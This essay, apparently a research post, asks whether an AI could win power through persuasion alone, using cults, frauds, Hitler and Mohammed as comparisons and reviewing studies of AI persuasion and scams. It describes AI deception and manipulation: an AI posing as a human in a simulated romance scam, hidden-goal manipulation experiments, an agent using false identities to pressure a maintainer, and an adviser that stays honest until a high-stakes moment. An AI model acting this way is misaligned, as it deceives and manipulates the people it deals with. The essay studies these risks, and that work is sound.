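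Aum's biological programme apparently harmed nobody. In 1990 members made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. It had no effect on mice, or on a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. They sprayed it anyway near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993 they tried anthrax, but used a vaccine strain. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, which nobody tested until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

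Danzig's explanation is that biology takes practical experience. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He added that with chemical weapons, a person with the right training can follow the recipe. The head of Aum's biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then viruses, so he was educated but working outside his field.

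Asahara's way of finding staff made this problem hard to fix. A government that wants a weapon can look for the best specialist in the country and hire him. Asahara had to choose from people who had joined a religious group for other reasons, and then only from those he could trust with a serious crime. Bleek says that ordinary members helped without necessarily knowing what they were helping with, while roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the killings and attacks themselves. That dozen was about one member in 800. Devotion may also have made the work worse, since people who had just watched the mice survive still went out and sprayed the liquid.

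The dozen stayed together partly out of belief and partly because of their crimes. The violence began after a follower drowned by accident in 1988 and Asahara had the body secretly burned. Early in 1989, members killed the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave. A few months later they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Anyone who had taken part in these crimes risked prison or worse by leaving. Asahara had to persuade his followers to commit the first crime, but after that, the danger of leaving also helped to keep them in the group.

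Aum's chemical weapons program was more successful than its biological one. Its two sarin attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed about 20 people and injured many more. Police arrested Asahara within two months of the second attack, and Japan executed him and twelve of his followers in 2018.

People disagree about how reassuring Aum's failure is. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that Aum failed despite its resources, dedicated personnel and high motivation. Bleek thinks the group's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might succeed. But Aum's money and scientists could have made it much more destructive without bringing it any closer to governing Japan. Even if Asahara had killed 20,000 people in Tokyo, the police and the army would have had no reason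 to obey him.

### The Rajneesh movement in Oregon

Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had a more realistic target. They bought a ranch in Oregon in 1981 and built a commune there, Rajneeshpuram. They also gained control of Antelope, a nearby town with a few dozen residents, by moving in and outvoting the existing residents, without having to persuade any of them.

The commune's leaders then tried the same thing on all of Wasco County. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* says they turned to the county after opponents blocked their attempt to make Rajneeshpuram a legal city in late 1983. They wanted control of the County Court, the county's governing board. Two of its three seats were up for election in November 1984.

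They did not have enough votes in a county of about 21,000 people (Török 1997), so Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, and other leaders planned to bring in thousands of homeless people from cities across the United States and register them as voters. The commune was offering these people food and a place to live, so even if they had all voted as Sheela wanted, she would have been buying their votes rather than persuading them. When watchdog groups called for a fraud investigation, the commune left hundreds of the homeless people in Portland and in The Dalles, the county seat.

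The leaders also decided to make their opponents too ill to vote. In September and October 1984, members contaminated salad bars in The Dalles with salmonella. CHDS's *Rajneeshee Bioterror Attack* says they did this at ten restaurants as practice for election day, and that at least 751 people fell ill in a county that usually reported fewer than five cases a year. Aum had far more money and better-qualified people but failed to cause an anthrax epidemic, though food poisoning is much easier to cause.

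The poisoning was still nearly useless as a way to win an election. The 751 victims equalled 3.6% of the county's population, and some were travellers, since The Dalles lies on an interstate highway. Even if all of them had been hostile voters too sick to vote, the poisoning could have changed only a close result. It would also have had to happen at the right time, without anyone guessing the cause.

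The election plan failed mainly because its opponents knew about it in advance. Officials made new voters show that they were eligible, local people turned out in large numbers, and the commune won neither seat. The poisoning stayed secret for longer. Health officials had considered a deliberate attack and thought it unlikely, and the cause was discovered only when the FBI investigated the group for other crimes. Relias Media's *Intentional Salmonellosis from Salad Bars* reports that investigators found a vial of the same strain in the commune's laboratory and that informants described members pouring cultures over the food. Two members were convicted in 1986. By then Rajneesh had publicly denounced Sheela, the American authorities had deported him, and the commune was breaking up.

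Antelope and Wasco County suggest, as a rough rule, that followers who vote as a bloc can take over any place where they outnumber the other voters. Rajneesh's followers were a majority in the village of Antelope but a minority in the county, and Oregon had officials above the county level who could stop them. Each takeover also gives people in the next target reason to be wary. After Antelope, residents of The Dalles could reasonably suspect that the commune wanted to run their government.

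### Albania's pyramid schemes

Albania shows what can happen when a fraud reaches a large part of a population. The fullest account is *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis, 2000). Jarvis was an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had warned the Albanian government about the schemes, so he had some interest in showing that the IMF had been right.

Albania came out of communism in 1991 as the poorest and most isolated country in Europe. Few people had experience of investing, and a transfer between two state banks could take more than 15 days. Companies began to take deposits that paid 4 or 5% interest a month. Some owned supermarkets or hotels, and many Albanians believed they also made money by smuggling goods into Yugoslavia, which was under United Nations sanctions. When the sanctions were suspended at the end of 1995, the companies raised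 their rates, and new schemes with no real business offered even higher ones. Jarvis gives these figures for four of them.

| Scheme | Monthly return offered in November 1996 | Depositors at the collapse | Sum owed to them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VEFA | 8% | 85,000 | 655 million dollars |
| Gjallica | 10% | 82,000 | 496 million dollars |
| Xhafferi | 44% (treble in three months) | 1,188,000 | 297 million dollars |
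| Sude | 41% (double in two months) | 13,000 | 38 million dollars |

Xhafferi would have had to turn each dollar into $81 to keep its promise for a year. Its depositors had an average of about $250 at stake, while VEFA's had over $7,000. People sold their houses to invest, and farmers sold their animals. One resident recalled that Tirana, the capital, smelled and sounded like a slaughterhouse in the autumn of 1996.

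Jarvis's text puts the schemes' liabilities at almost half of Albania's yearly output, or 1.2 billion dollars in November 1996, while his table of the main schemes puts them at 1.7 billion, or 64% of output. Both figures are a kind of stated balance, because they include interest that the companies promised and never paid. Interest made up more than 40% of what VEFA owed. The number of investors is also uncertain. The table implies that 51% of the population invested, while Jarvis's shorter article, *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (2000), puts the share at about two-thirds. Some people must have put money into several schemes, and others invested for a whole family.

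The promoters had considerable help from the state. Several companies gave money to the ruling Democratic Party for the 1996 elections and paid for advertisements on its candidates' posters. Ministers went to their parties. President Sali Berisha defended the companies against accusations of money laundering, and in November 1996 the prime minister accepted a medal in honour of VEFA's fifth anniversary. The governor of the central bank had urged the government for months to close the schemes, but hardly anyone supported him. Some investors suspected fraud but expected the government to protect the companies, or hoped to get out in time. Like Madoff, the promoters combined talk, real payments and borrowed credibility, which in their case came from the government.

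Sude failed first, in November 1996. According to UnHerd, its founder told the crowd outside, "My game is over." Riots began when more companies went bankrupt in January. By March the government had lost control of the south, most of the army and police had deserted, and looters had taken up to a million weapons. The government resigned on 8 March 1997. About 2,000 people died in the violence, and an Italian-led force had to help restore order. The schemes were only part of the cause, because many Albanians already believed the government had rigged the May 1996 elections. But nobody else in this history did as much damage to a state mostly through false promises about money.

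None of the promoters came to power as a result. Gjallica's owners fled to Turkey, Sude's founder went to prison, and by March 1998 every owner who had not fled was in jail. Schemes with political connections lasted longer. In January 1997 the government froze about $250 million belonging to Xhafferi and Populli, which Jarvis calls two of the least politically connected schemes. VEFA was still advertising on television during the worst of the fighting. It and other well-connected companies held out for another year with the help of lawyers, threats and, in one case, what Jarvis calls a virtual private army of security guards.

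Depositors are hard to turn into a political movement. They wanted the promoters to pay them, and they became the promoters' most dangerous enemies on the day the payments stopped. The politicians had taken money from the companies without promising to obey them, and they lost office in the same collapse. The promoters had also grown by competing with one another for deposits, and each rise in interest rates brought the end closer for all of them. A fraud of this kind can help to destroy a government, but its organisers then owe money to a large number of armed people.

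### The Unification Church in Japan

The Unification Church's London workshops won few lasting converts, but the church did much better in Japan, where it collected money for decades by methods that included telling people that their dead ancestors were suffering and would harm the family unless they paid. The people asking for money did not claim to control the ancestors, so this was a false warning rather than a threat and counts as persuasion alone, though a frightened widow might not have seen the difference.

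The Tokyo District Court, which ordered the Unification Church's dissolution in March 2025, found that the church had taken about 20.4 billion yen (roughly 130 million dollars) from victims over some 40 years. The church objected that 18.6 billion of this came from settlements, according to The Japan News' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order; Liquification Process to Begin* (2026). The Japan News' *Former Unification Church Files Special Appeal to Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the High Court confirmed a narrower figure of 7.4 billion yen in damages to at least 506 people between 1973 and 2016. That is an average of almost 15 million yen, or nearly 100,000 dollars, per person. The church's assets, about 118 billion yen in early 2023, were much larger than either figure, presumably because many followers gave money and never asked for it back.

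The church also cultivated politicians. A survey by the governing Liberal Democratic Party in September 2022 found that 179 of its 379 members of parliament had some dealings with the church or its affiliates, including, in some cases, help with their election campaigns. It is much harder to show that these ties changed what the government did. The party's conservatives agreed with the church about family values and communism, and would probably have held the same opinions without it. The church may have gained protection, or at least a lack of attention. Complaints about its fundraising continued even after it promised in 2009 to obey the rules.

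The church lost this protection after a scandal. In July 2022 a man with a grudge against the church shot dead the former prime minister Shinzo Abe, believing that Abe had ties to it. The killing drew attention to the donations and, as RYT9's *ศาลฎีกาญี่ปุ่นยืนคำสั่งยุบ "โบสถ์แห่งความสามัคคี"* reports from the Kyodo news agency, to the church's relations with governing-party politicians. By October 2023 the embarrassment the church caused politicians outweighed the help its volunteers gave them, and a government led by the same party asked the courts to dissolve the church.

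The High Court upheld the dissolution order on 4 March 2026, and it took effect at once. The Supreme Court rejected the church's last appeal on 22 June, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church*. A lawyer appointed by the District Court is now selling the assets to compensate victims. The church lasted much longer than Aum, which a court also dissolved, and it still exists. Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order* says the group can continue as an unincorporated association without tax benefits. Its followers are therefore as free to believe and give money as before, and the organisation has lost only its legal privileges and accumulated wealth.

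### Hitler and the economic crisis

Alexander ranks Hitler and Mohammed above any cult leader as persuaders because both ended up ruling a country. We can roughly separate what they gained by talking from what they gained in other ways.

Hitler was a famous speaker by the early 1920s, and his trial for the failed 1923 coup made him known across Germany. His party still did poorly in elections until the Depression, which suggests that oratory alone was not enough.

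| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Average unemployment that year |
|---|---:|---:|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 1.4 million |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 3.1 million |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 5.6 million |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 5.6 million |

Hitler multiplied his vote by fourteen in four years with much the same message. The comparison somewhat understates his own influence, because Prussia, by far the largest state, still banned him from speaking in public in May 1928. But Selb and Munzert's finding that his speeches made almost no difference to local results also suggests that something besides his speaking drove the rise. The Depression does not explain everything either. Every other party campaigned in it too, and the Communists, who also promised to sweep away the existing system, rose only from 10.6% to 16.9%. The Nazis offered something that millions of desperate voters preferred, and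 they had a national organisation to promote it. That involved persuasion of some kind, though a great many people besides Hitler did the persuading.

Hitler also never won a majority in a free election. President Paul von Hindenburg refused to make him chancellor in August 1932, and by the end of the year the Nazi party had lost two million votes and was short of money. But in January 1933 Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor who wanted to return to government, struck a bargain with Hitler. Hitler would be chancellor and Papen his deputy, in a cabinet with only three Nazis. Each had something the other needed, since Papen and his friends had almost no popular support and Hitler had a third of the voters, and Papen thought he could control Hitler.

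Hitler also relied heavily on force to gain power. The Nazis' private army, the SA, had some 400,000 men by then, about four times as many as the German army, and had spent years beating up opponents. Once Hitler was chancellor, the police were partly on its side. After the parliament building burned down in February 1933, the government suspended civil liberties and arrested thousands of Communists. Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9% of the vote in the election that March. Parliament then gave Hitler the power to rule by decree, with SA men in the building and the Communist members in prison or in hiding.

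### Mohammed's alliances and wars

Much less is certain about Mohammed, since the main surviving biographies date from more than a century after his death. On the traditional account, he preached in Mecca for about twelve years and won perhaps one or two hundred committed followers, an impressive result and about the size of a successful small cult. This period is the best evidence of what he achieved by persuasion alone, because he had no army and little to offer his followers, and the city's leaders persecuted some of them.

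Mohammed's position changed in 622, when he moved to Medina. The Arab tribes there were exhausted from fighting each other, and some of their leaders wanted an outsider to settle their disputes. He had to convince them that he was the right man, but they were already looking for somebody. He gained territory, allies and fighters. He raided Mecca's caravans, fought its armies several times with mixed results, and signed a truce in 628. Two years later he took Mecca almost without a battle, with about 10,000 men, and then won over some of his former enemies with large gifts.

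After that, many tribes across Arabia sent delegations to submit to him. When he died in 632, a number of them stopped paying their dues or followed rival prophets, and his successor, Abu Bakr, had to fight them for about a year to hold the state together. These tribes had apparently submitted more because he was winning than because they believed in him. His early followers mostly stayed loyal, and they led the new state.

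*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the essay that proposes a portfolio of human proxies, concedes that religious converts are hard to get and that most religions grow mainly through high birth rates, military conquest or official adoption, as when Rome adopted Christianity. A persuader who depended on any of these would have to wait generations, win a war or first persuade a ruler.

### What persuasion contributed

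Without persuasion, Hitler would have had no party to bargain with in 1933, and nobody in Medina would have heard of Mohammed. Persuasion won each of them a loyal core of followers, which then became valuable to people who already had power or badly needed help. German conservatives wanted a mass movement behind them, and the tribes of Medina wanted an arbitrator. Asahara had as many followers as either man had in his early years, but nobody in power in Japan had any use for them. The Albanian promoters and the Unification Church did have something politicians wanted, so politicians protected them for as long as it was convenient.

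On this reading, persuasion alone can win at least a few hundred to a few thousand devoted people. Going from there to control of a country has depended each time on a crisis and on other people who saw an advantage in helping. An AI with many proxies would be more likely to find the right crisis, but most of the proxies would spend their time with a small following and little power, as Hitler did in 1928.

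The bargain of January 1933 also gives some cause for concern, because it suggests that when power is concentrated in a few hands, a persuader may need to convince only a few people. After Hitler's years of speeches to millions, the decision to make him chancellor came down to President Hindenburg, who was 85. But Hindenburg disliked Hitler and had already turned him down. It was mostly Papen who changed his mind, with help from the president's son and his chief of staff, and Hindenburg listened because he had known and trusted these men for years.

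## Which human limits would bind an AI

Papen could change Hindenburg's mind because the two had known each other for years. Nobody has time for many such friendships, but an AI might have time for millions. It would still face much the same listeners, banks and police as a human persuader, so it would escape only some of the limits that held back the swindlers and cult leaders.

| Limit on human persuaders | Likely effect of AI | Basis |
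|---|---|---|
| The persuader's hours | Removes it | Experiments, and the fact that software can run many copies |
| The listener's hours | Keeps it, and may tighten it | Listeners are still human, but the tightening is conjecture |
| Accomplices who may talk | Removes many of them, but not those who handle money or act in the physical world | Interviews with scam workers, partly conjecture |
| Records left behind | Tightens it if outsiders keep and read the records | Conjecture |
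| The need for payouts | Keeps it for Ponzi schemes | Arithmetic |
| The need for borrowed credibility | Loosens it while people still trust references | Conjecture |
| The need for isolation and force | Keeps it | A few case reports, otherwise conjecture |

### Hours for conversation

Jones had about one minute a day for each of his 900 followers at Jonestown. An AI could talk to all 900 at once, for as long as each wanted to listen. *Artificial Influence* notes that AI systems don't get tired and often cost less per conversation than people do. By Herley's reasoning, cheap conversation also makes it profitable to pursue people who will probably refuse.

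Cost still matters, though. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders of romance scams, most of them low-level workers whom gangs had trafficked to compounds in Southeast Asia. The insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to AI models. The researchers expect falling prices to remove that barrier.

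A listener has the same number of hours in a day whether the persuader is a human or an AI. If Anna spends an hour each evening chatting online and ten AI systems compete for it, they get six minutes each on average. One she particularly likes might get the whole hour, but not the hours she needs for work and sleep, unless she gives those up too. If AI greatly increases the number of persuaders, each will find it harder to get anyone's attention.

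### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence of what an AI gains from its speed comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. One group of human experts came from the study's tournament. In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

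| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

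All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, none of the 275 laypeople and debaters did better than the AI average.

AI also won over more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. This counts against the idea that a better persuader only wins the same people more thoroughly, at least for opinions on policy, though joining a cult takes much more commitment than changing a survey answer.

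Before the second experiment, the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and showed what it would have said in their place. Their results improved by only about one point, which could easily have been chance. Normally the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

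The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

This is less alarming than Mowshowitz's picture of an AI that reads every signal and searches for the perfect sentence. It also suggests that the AI's advantage might shrink in a telephone call, where it would need about two minutes to say what it can write in a second, but this is conjecture because all the conversations were by text. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and the AI might not have beaten a friend or a family doctor.

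Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An AI could talk to the same person every week, which few human persuaders could do, but the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

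### What people did with their own money

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each listener could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. In total, the 1,528 people who talked to the AI donated about £325 extra, and the 1,019 who talked to canvassers donated about £67 extra.

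These people gave up real money, so the result is better evidence than a change in opinion. It counts against the view that trained humans are already close to the limit in fundraising. But it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier objection that a similar test, with a £20 bonus, showed little about persuading people to act against their own interest. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, and someone who gave 50 pence for that reason would probably not regret it on learning that an AI had asked, whereas Madoff's victims would not have invested if they had known the truth. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

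A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), came somewhat closer to fraud. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial part, the researchers told participants they were trying out an investment platform. Some participants talked to an AI secretly instructed to favour one of two invented funds, while others read cards that favoured one. Everyone could then stake a small bonus, £1 in Britain, on the investment plan they had chosen. Those who had talked to the AI were more likely to stake it.

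In the other parts of the study, the AI made no significant difference to whether people gave up part of a bonus for a political cause or for a trial of a food supplement. Success in one setting did not predict success in another. Perhaps people were more willing to stake money when they hoped to get more back, as investors in a Ponzi scheme do.

Akbulut and colleagues also explicitly told some of the AIs to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear. In the political conversations, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of those AIs' replies, compared with 8.8% for AIs that had only a hidden goal. The extra manipulation usually made little difference to what people believed or did. So an AI may not need a cult leader's manipulative tactics to persuade people, at least when the stakes are this low.

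### Whether bigger models persuade better

Increasing a model's size brings sharply diminishing gains in persuasiveness, so size alone is unlikely to widen AI's lead over humans quickly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on American political issues, and tested the messages on 25,982 people. Persuasiveness followed a logarithmic curve, on which each tenfold increase in size adds about the same small amount.

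*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* appeared in a journal in 2025. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, a single message moved opinion by 5.77 points on average, and a model ten times larger than the largest at the time might add less than one point. At that rate, gaining another five points would require a model more than 100,000 times larger. The larger models did better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on the subject. The best models already did both almost every time, so they had little room to improve on either.

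This apparent ceiling applies only to a message of about 200 words from a model with no special training in persuasion. A later study covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 91,000 conversations with AI. It found that model size was not the main cause of persuasiveness and that very small models could be trained to persuade as well as huge ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). EurekAlert! reports that further training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, but often made them less truthful. A 51% improvement would raise a 6-point shift in opinion to about 9 points.

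Better tailoring may not add much either. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This counts against the convex hull argument, in which an AI wins most people by choosing the right approach for each. But tailoring may work better outside politics, since it may be easier to notice that someone is lonely than to find the right political argument for him.

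### Accomplices and simulated scams

A swindler who replaces his staff with software has fewer people who might betray him. Gressel and colleagues studied a scam operation in Myanmar with about 300 workers, 87% of whom contacted victims and won their trust. If software replaced those workers, about 39 people would remain. If each person has a 1% chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one does would fall from 95% to 32%.

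The real effect could be larger, because AI would first replace the low-level workers, who are often victims and have good reason to talk once they escape. Many of the researchers' informants were such workers. The remaining senior staff would have less reason to talk because, like Madoff's few employees, they are guilty and well paid.

A week-long experiment tested whether AI could do the low-level work. The 22 participants were told they would get to know two partners online. One was an AI posing as a human, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training based on real scammers' methods. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

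This is weak evidence that AI is better than a real swindler. The human partners had no experience of fraud and much less to gain than a swindler does. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some participants may have preferred the first app. Participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying, and they lost nothing by installing the app.

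The result does suggest that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but people accepted its excuses. All 34 insiders from real operations who were interviewed from late 2024 on said workers used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages and draft replies. But the gangs still gave the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, to their most skilled humans because they considered it too important to leave to a machine.

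Evidence on older people is thinner. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them, or 11%, clicked on a link in at least one email. The volunteers received 268 emails in all, and about 4% of these got a click. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, and clicking on a link is a much smaller step than sending money. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

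An AI acting on its own would probably still need human accomplices for tasks such as signing for a parcel or meeting a banker. They might be less reliable than Madoff's staff, who had worked with him for years, and each would have an unusual story that they could sell to a newspaper.

### Records left behind

Jones kept pausing his tape recorder on the last day, and Madoff's staff altered old statements. Lies that Madoff told over lunch left no record unless the listener wrote them down. It would be harder for a chatbot running on a company's computers to leave gaps in the record or alter it, because the company can store every conversation in full where the chatbot can't change it.

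Investigators could also question an AI in a way that was impossible with Madoff, by giving a copy of it the same conversation thousands of times and seeing how often it lied. If it lies in one conversation out of 1,000, investigators who run 3,000 trials have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This assumes that the AI behaves the same way during a test, and a capable one might not.

But somebody has to read the records and understand them. The SEC had plenty of evidence about Madoff and still missed his fraud. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used content filters on 250 simulated romance-scam conversations, covering the stages before the request for money. None of the filters correctly flagged any of the conversations, because each message looked friendly and harmless on its own. When a filter did flag something, it was innocent, such as a joke classed as harassment.

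A small model that can persuade as well as a large one would make the problem worse, because a swindler could run it on his own computer and delete the records. His bank and his victims would still have their own records, as they do now. AI therefore tightens this limit mainly when a company runs and monitors the system, and much less when a criminal runs his own copy.

### Payouts and borrowed credibility

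An AI running a Ponzi scheme would eventually run out of money, as Madoff did, however persuasive it was. It could avoid this by showing people invented profits and disappearing before they tried to withdraw them. Many romance scammers do something similar, although Gressel and colleagues found that the scammers often let victims withdraw some real money early on. A swindler who starts with no money, human or AI, can't afford those early payouts.

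AI probably makes borrowed credibility easier to fake. Holmes had to put drug companies' logos on her reports herself and then wait years for the next reference. An AI could invent a dozen convincing referees in a minute and answer questions as each of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that used false identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

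If forged references become common, though, people will trust references less. Anna might stop believing a letter from the bank and start calling the manager on a number she already has. That would restore the limit, but it would also make it harder for honest strangers to be believed. We can only guess how quickly people would adjust. Banks have warned about email fraud for decades, and people still click on links in fraudulent emails.

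Chatbots from well-known companies have a different advantage. People already trust them before a conversation starts, much as Madoff's clients trusted him as a former chairman of Nasdaq. But millions of conversations depend on the same reputation. If one of Stanford's salesmen had lied, customers might have blamed only that salesman, whereas a proven lie by a popular chatbot would make people suspicious of every copy.

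### Isolation, force and attachment to chatbots

At Jonestown, Jones controlled the radio, the passports and the only road out. A chatbot reaches people through a phone that also connects them to their relatives, their bank and the police. It can't physically confine anyone without guards, whom it would have to persuade or pay, and it would then depend on a few dozen armed people, as Jones did.

People can isolate themselves, however. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in treatment for a first episode of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. He became secretive and spent most evenings alone with an AI. He was already ill, though, and his parents noticed the change and reported it.

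Cases of "AI psychosis" like this one interest people who worry about devotion to AI. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest a mechanism they call provisional, in which a user's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's flattery and false statements. *The Parallel Consultation* warns that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence can't show whether chatbots cause or worsen the illness. For example, someone who is becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot all night because he is ill.

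Nobody has a reliable figure for how often chatbots cause or worsen psychosis or mania. A case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of either condition each week. The estimate comes from an automated analysis that was not peer reviewed, and it includes people who would have been ill anyway, of whom there must be many among 800 million users. If we assume, purely for illustration, that chatbots caused or worsened 1% of these cases, that would be 5,600 people, about six times the population of Jonestown.

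Doctors have only recently begun to look for such cases systematically. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues reviewed patients' records at an American hospital for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). They say the earlier evidence was mainly case reports, opinion articles and simulated experiments, apart from one published analysis from Denmark.

These cases show that some people can form a very strong attachment to a chatbot without meeting a human leader. They are weaker evidence that people would obey one. Jones had a plan and got his followers to carry it out, while a chatbot that flatters a deluded user mostly agrees with what he already believes. To match a cult leader, an AI would have to lead many such people towards a goal they didn't start with, and unstable people are hard to organise. The delusions do suggest that the first step, getting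 someone to trust a machine above his family, may be easier than it sounds.

### Trust earned by useful advice

Frauds and cults may also be the wrong comparison for AI. A swindler asks people to trust him before he has done anything for them, or pays them with other people's money. An AI could earn trust by giving someone years of good advice about taxes, illnesses and quarrels. If it then gave one piece of harmful advice, that person would have good reason to follow it, because hundreds of earlier pieces of advice had been good.

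This is not quite persuasion alone, because Anna would not have trusted the AI without its good advice. That advice is a real benefit, like the 200 dollars that the stranger brought back on Tuesday. Madoff was ruined because he could pay Ben only with Anna's money. By contrast, an AI that helps Ben with his tax return takes nothing from Anna, so it could go on helping indefinitely.

A good record is also weaker evidence of honesty than people tend to think. Suppose one adviser in 100 is dishonest, and the dishonest ones give honest advice until they see a decision worth cheating on. After 1,000 good answers, the chance that Anna's adviser is dishonest is still one in 100, because both kinds would have given her the same answers. She has learned that her adviser is competent, but not whether it will cheat her when the stakes are high.

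The usual reply is that Anna could check important advice with a rival AI, her bank or her sister before following it. If three rival AIs each have an independent 70% chance of spotting a falsehood, at least one will spot it 97% of the time. If they learned from the same material and share blind spots, the figure could be close to 70%, and they might all be wrong in the same direction.

Some evidence suggests that outside help protects people from scams. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) reports that AI assistance made people significantly better at detecting them. In focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or over, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues found that participants often relied on trusted people to detect scams (*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, 2025). An 85-year-old retired physician, one of the volunteers who clicked on Heiding and Lermen's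 emails, had recently almost lost money to a real swindler, but his bank declined the transaction.

Such help only works if people want it. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, participants under 25 were worse than older ones at recognising fake job offers and less likely to find the AI's assistance useful. Listeners in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* could hardly tell when a persuader was saying something false, so they would have had little reason to seek a second opinion. Even people who get a second opinion may reject it, as George Shultz did when his grandson warned him about Theranos.

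A lie told to many people is also much more likely to be exposed than a lie told to one. If each listener has an independent 1% chance of exposing a false statement, an AI that tells it to 500 people has a 99% chance of being exposed, compared with 1% if it tells only an elderly president. Important people have advisers who should raise that chance, but Hindenburg's advisers helped persuade him to appoint Hitler chancellor.

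Some advice can't be checked before it is too late. A rival AI could tell Anna that a bank doesn't exist or that a promised return is impossible. It would have much more trouble checking advice to trust one colleague over another, or to accept a job in a different city. Sincere advice of this kind can also turn out badly, so even afterwards she would find it hard to prove that the AI had deceived her.
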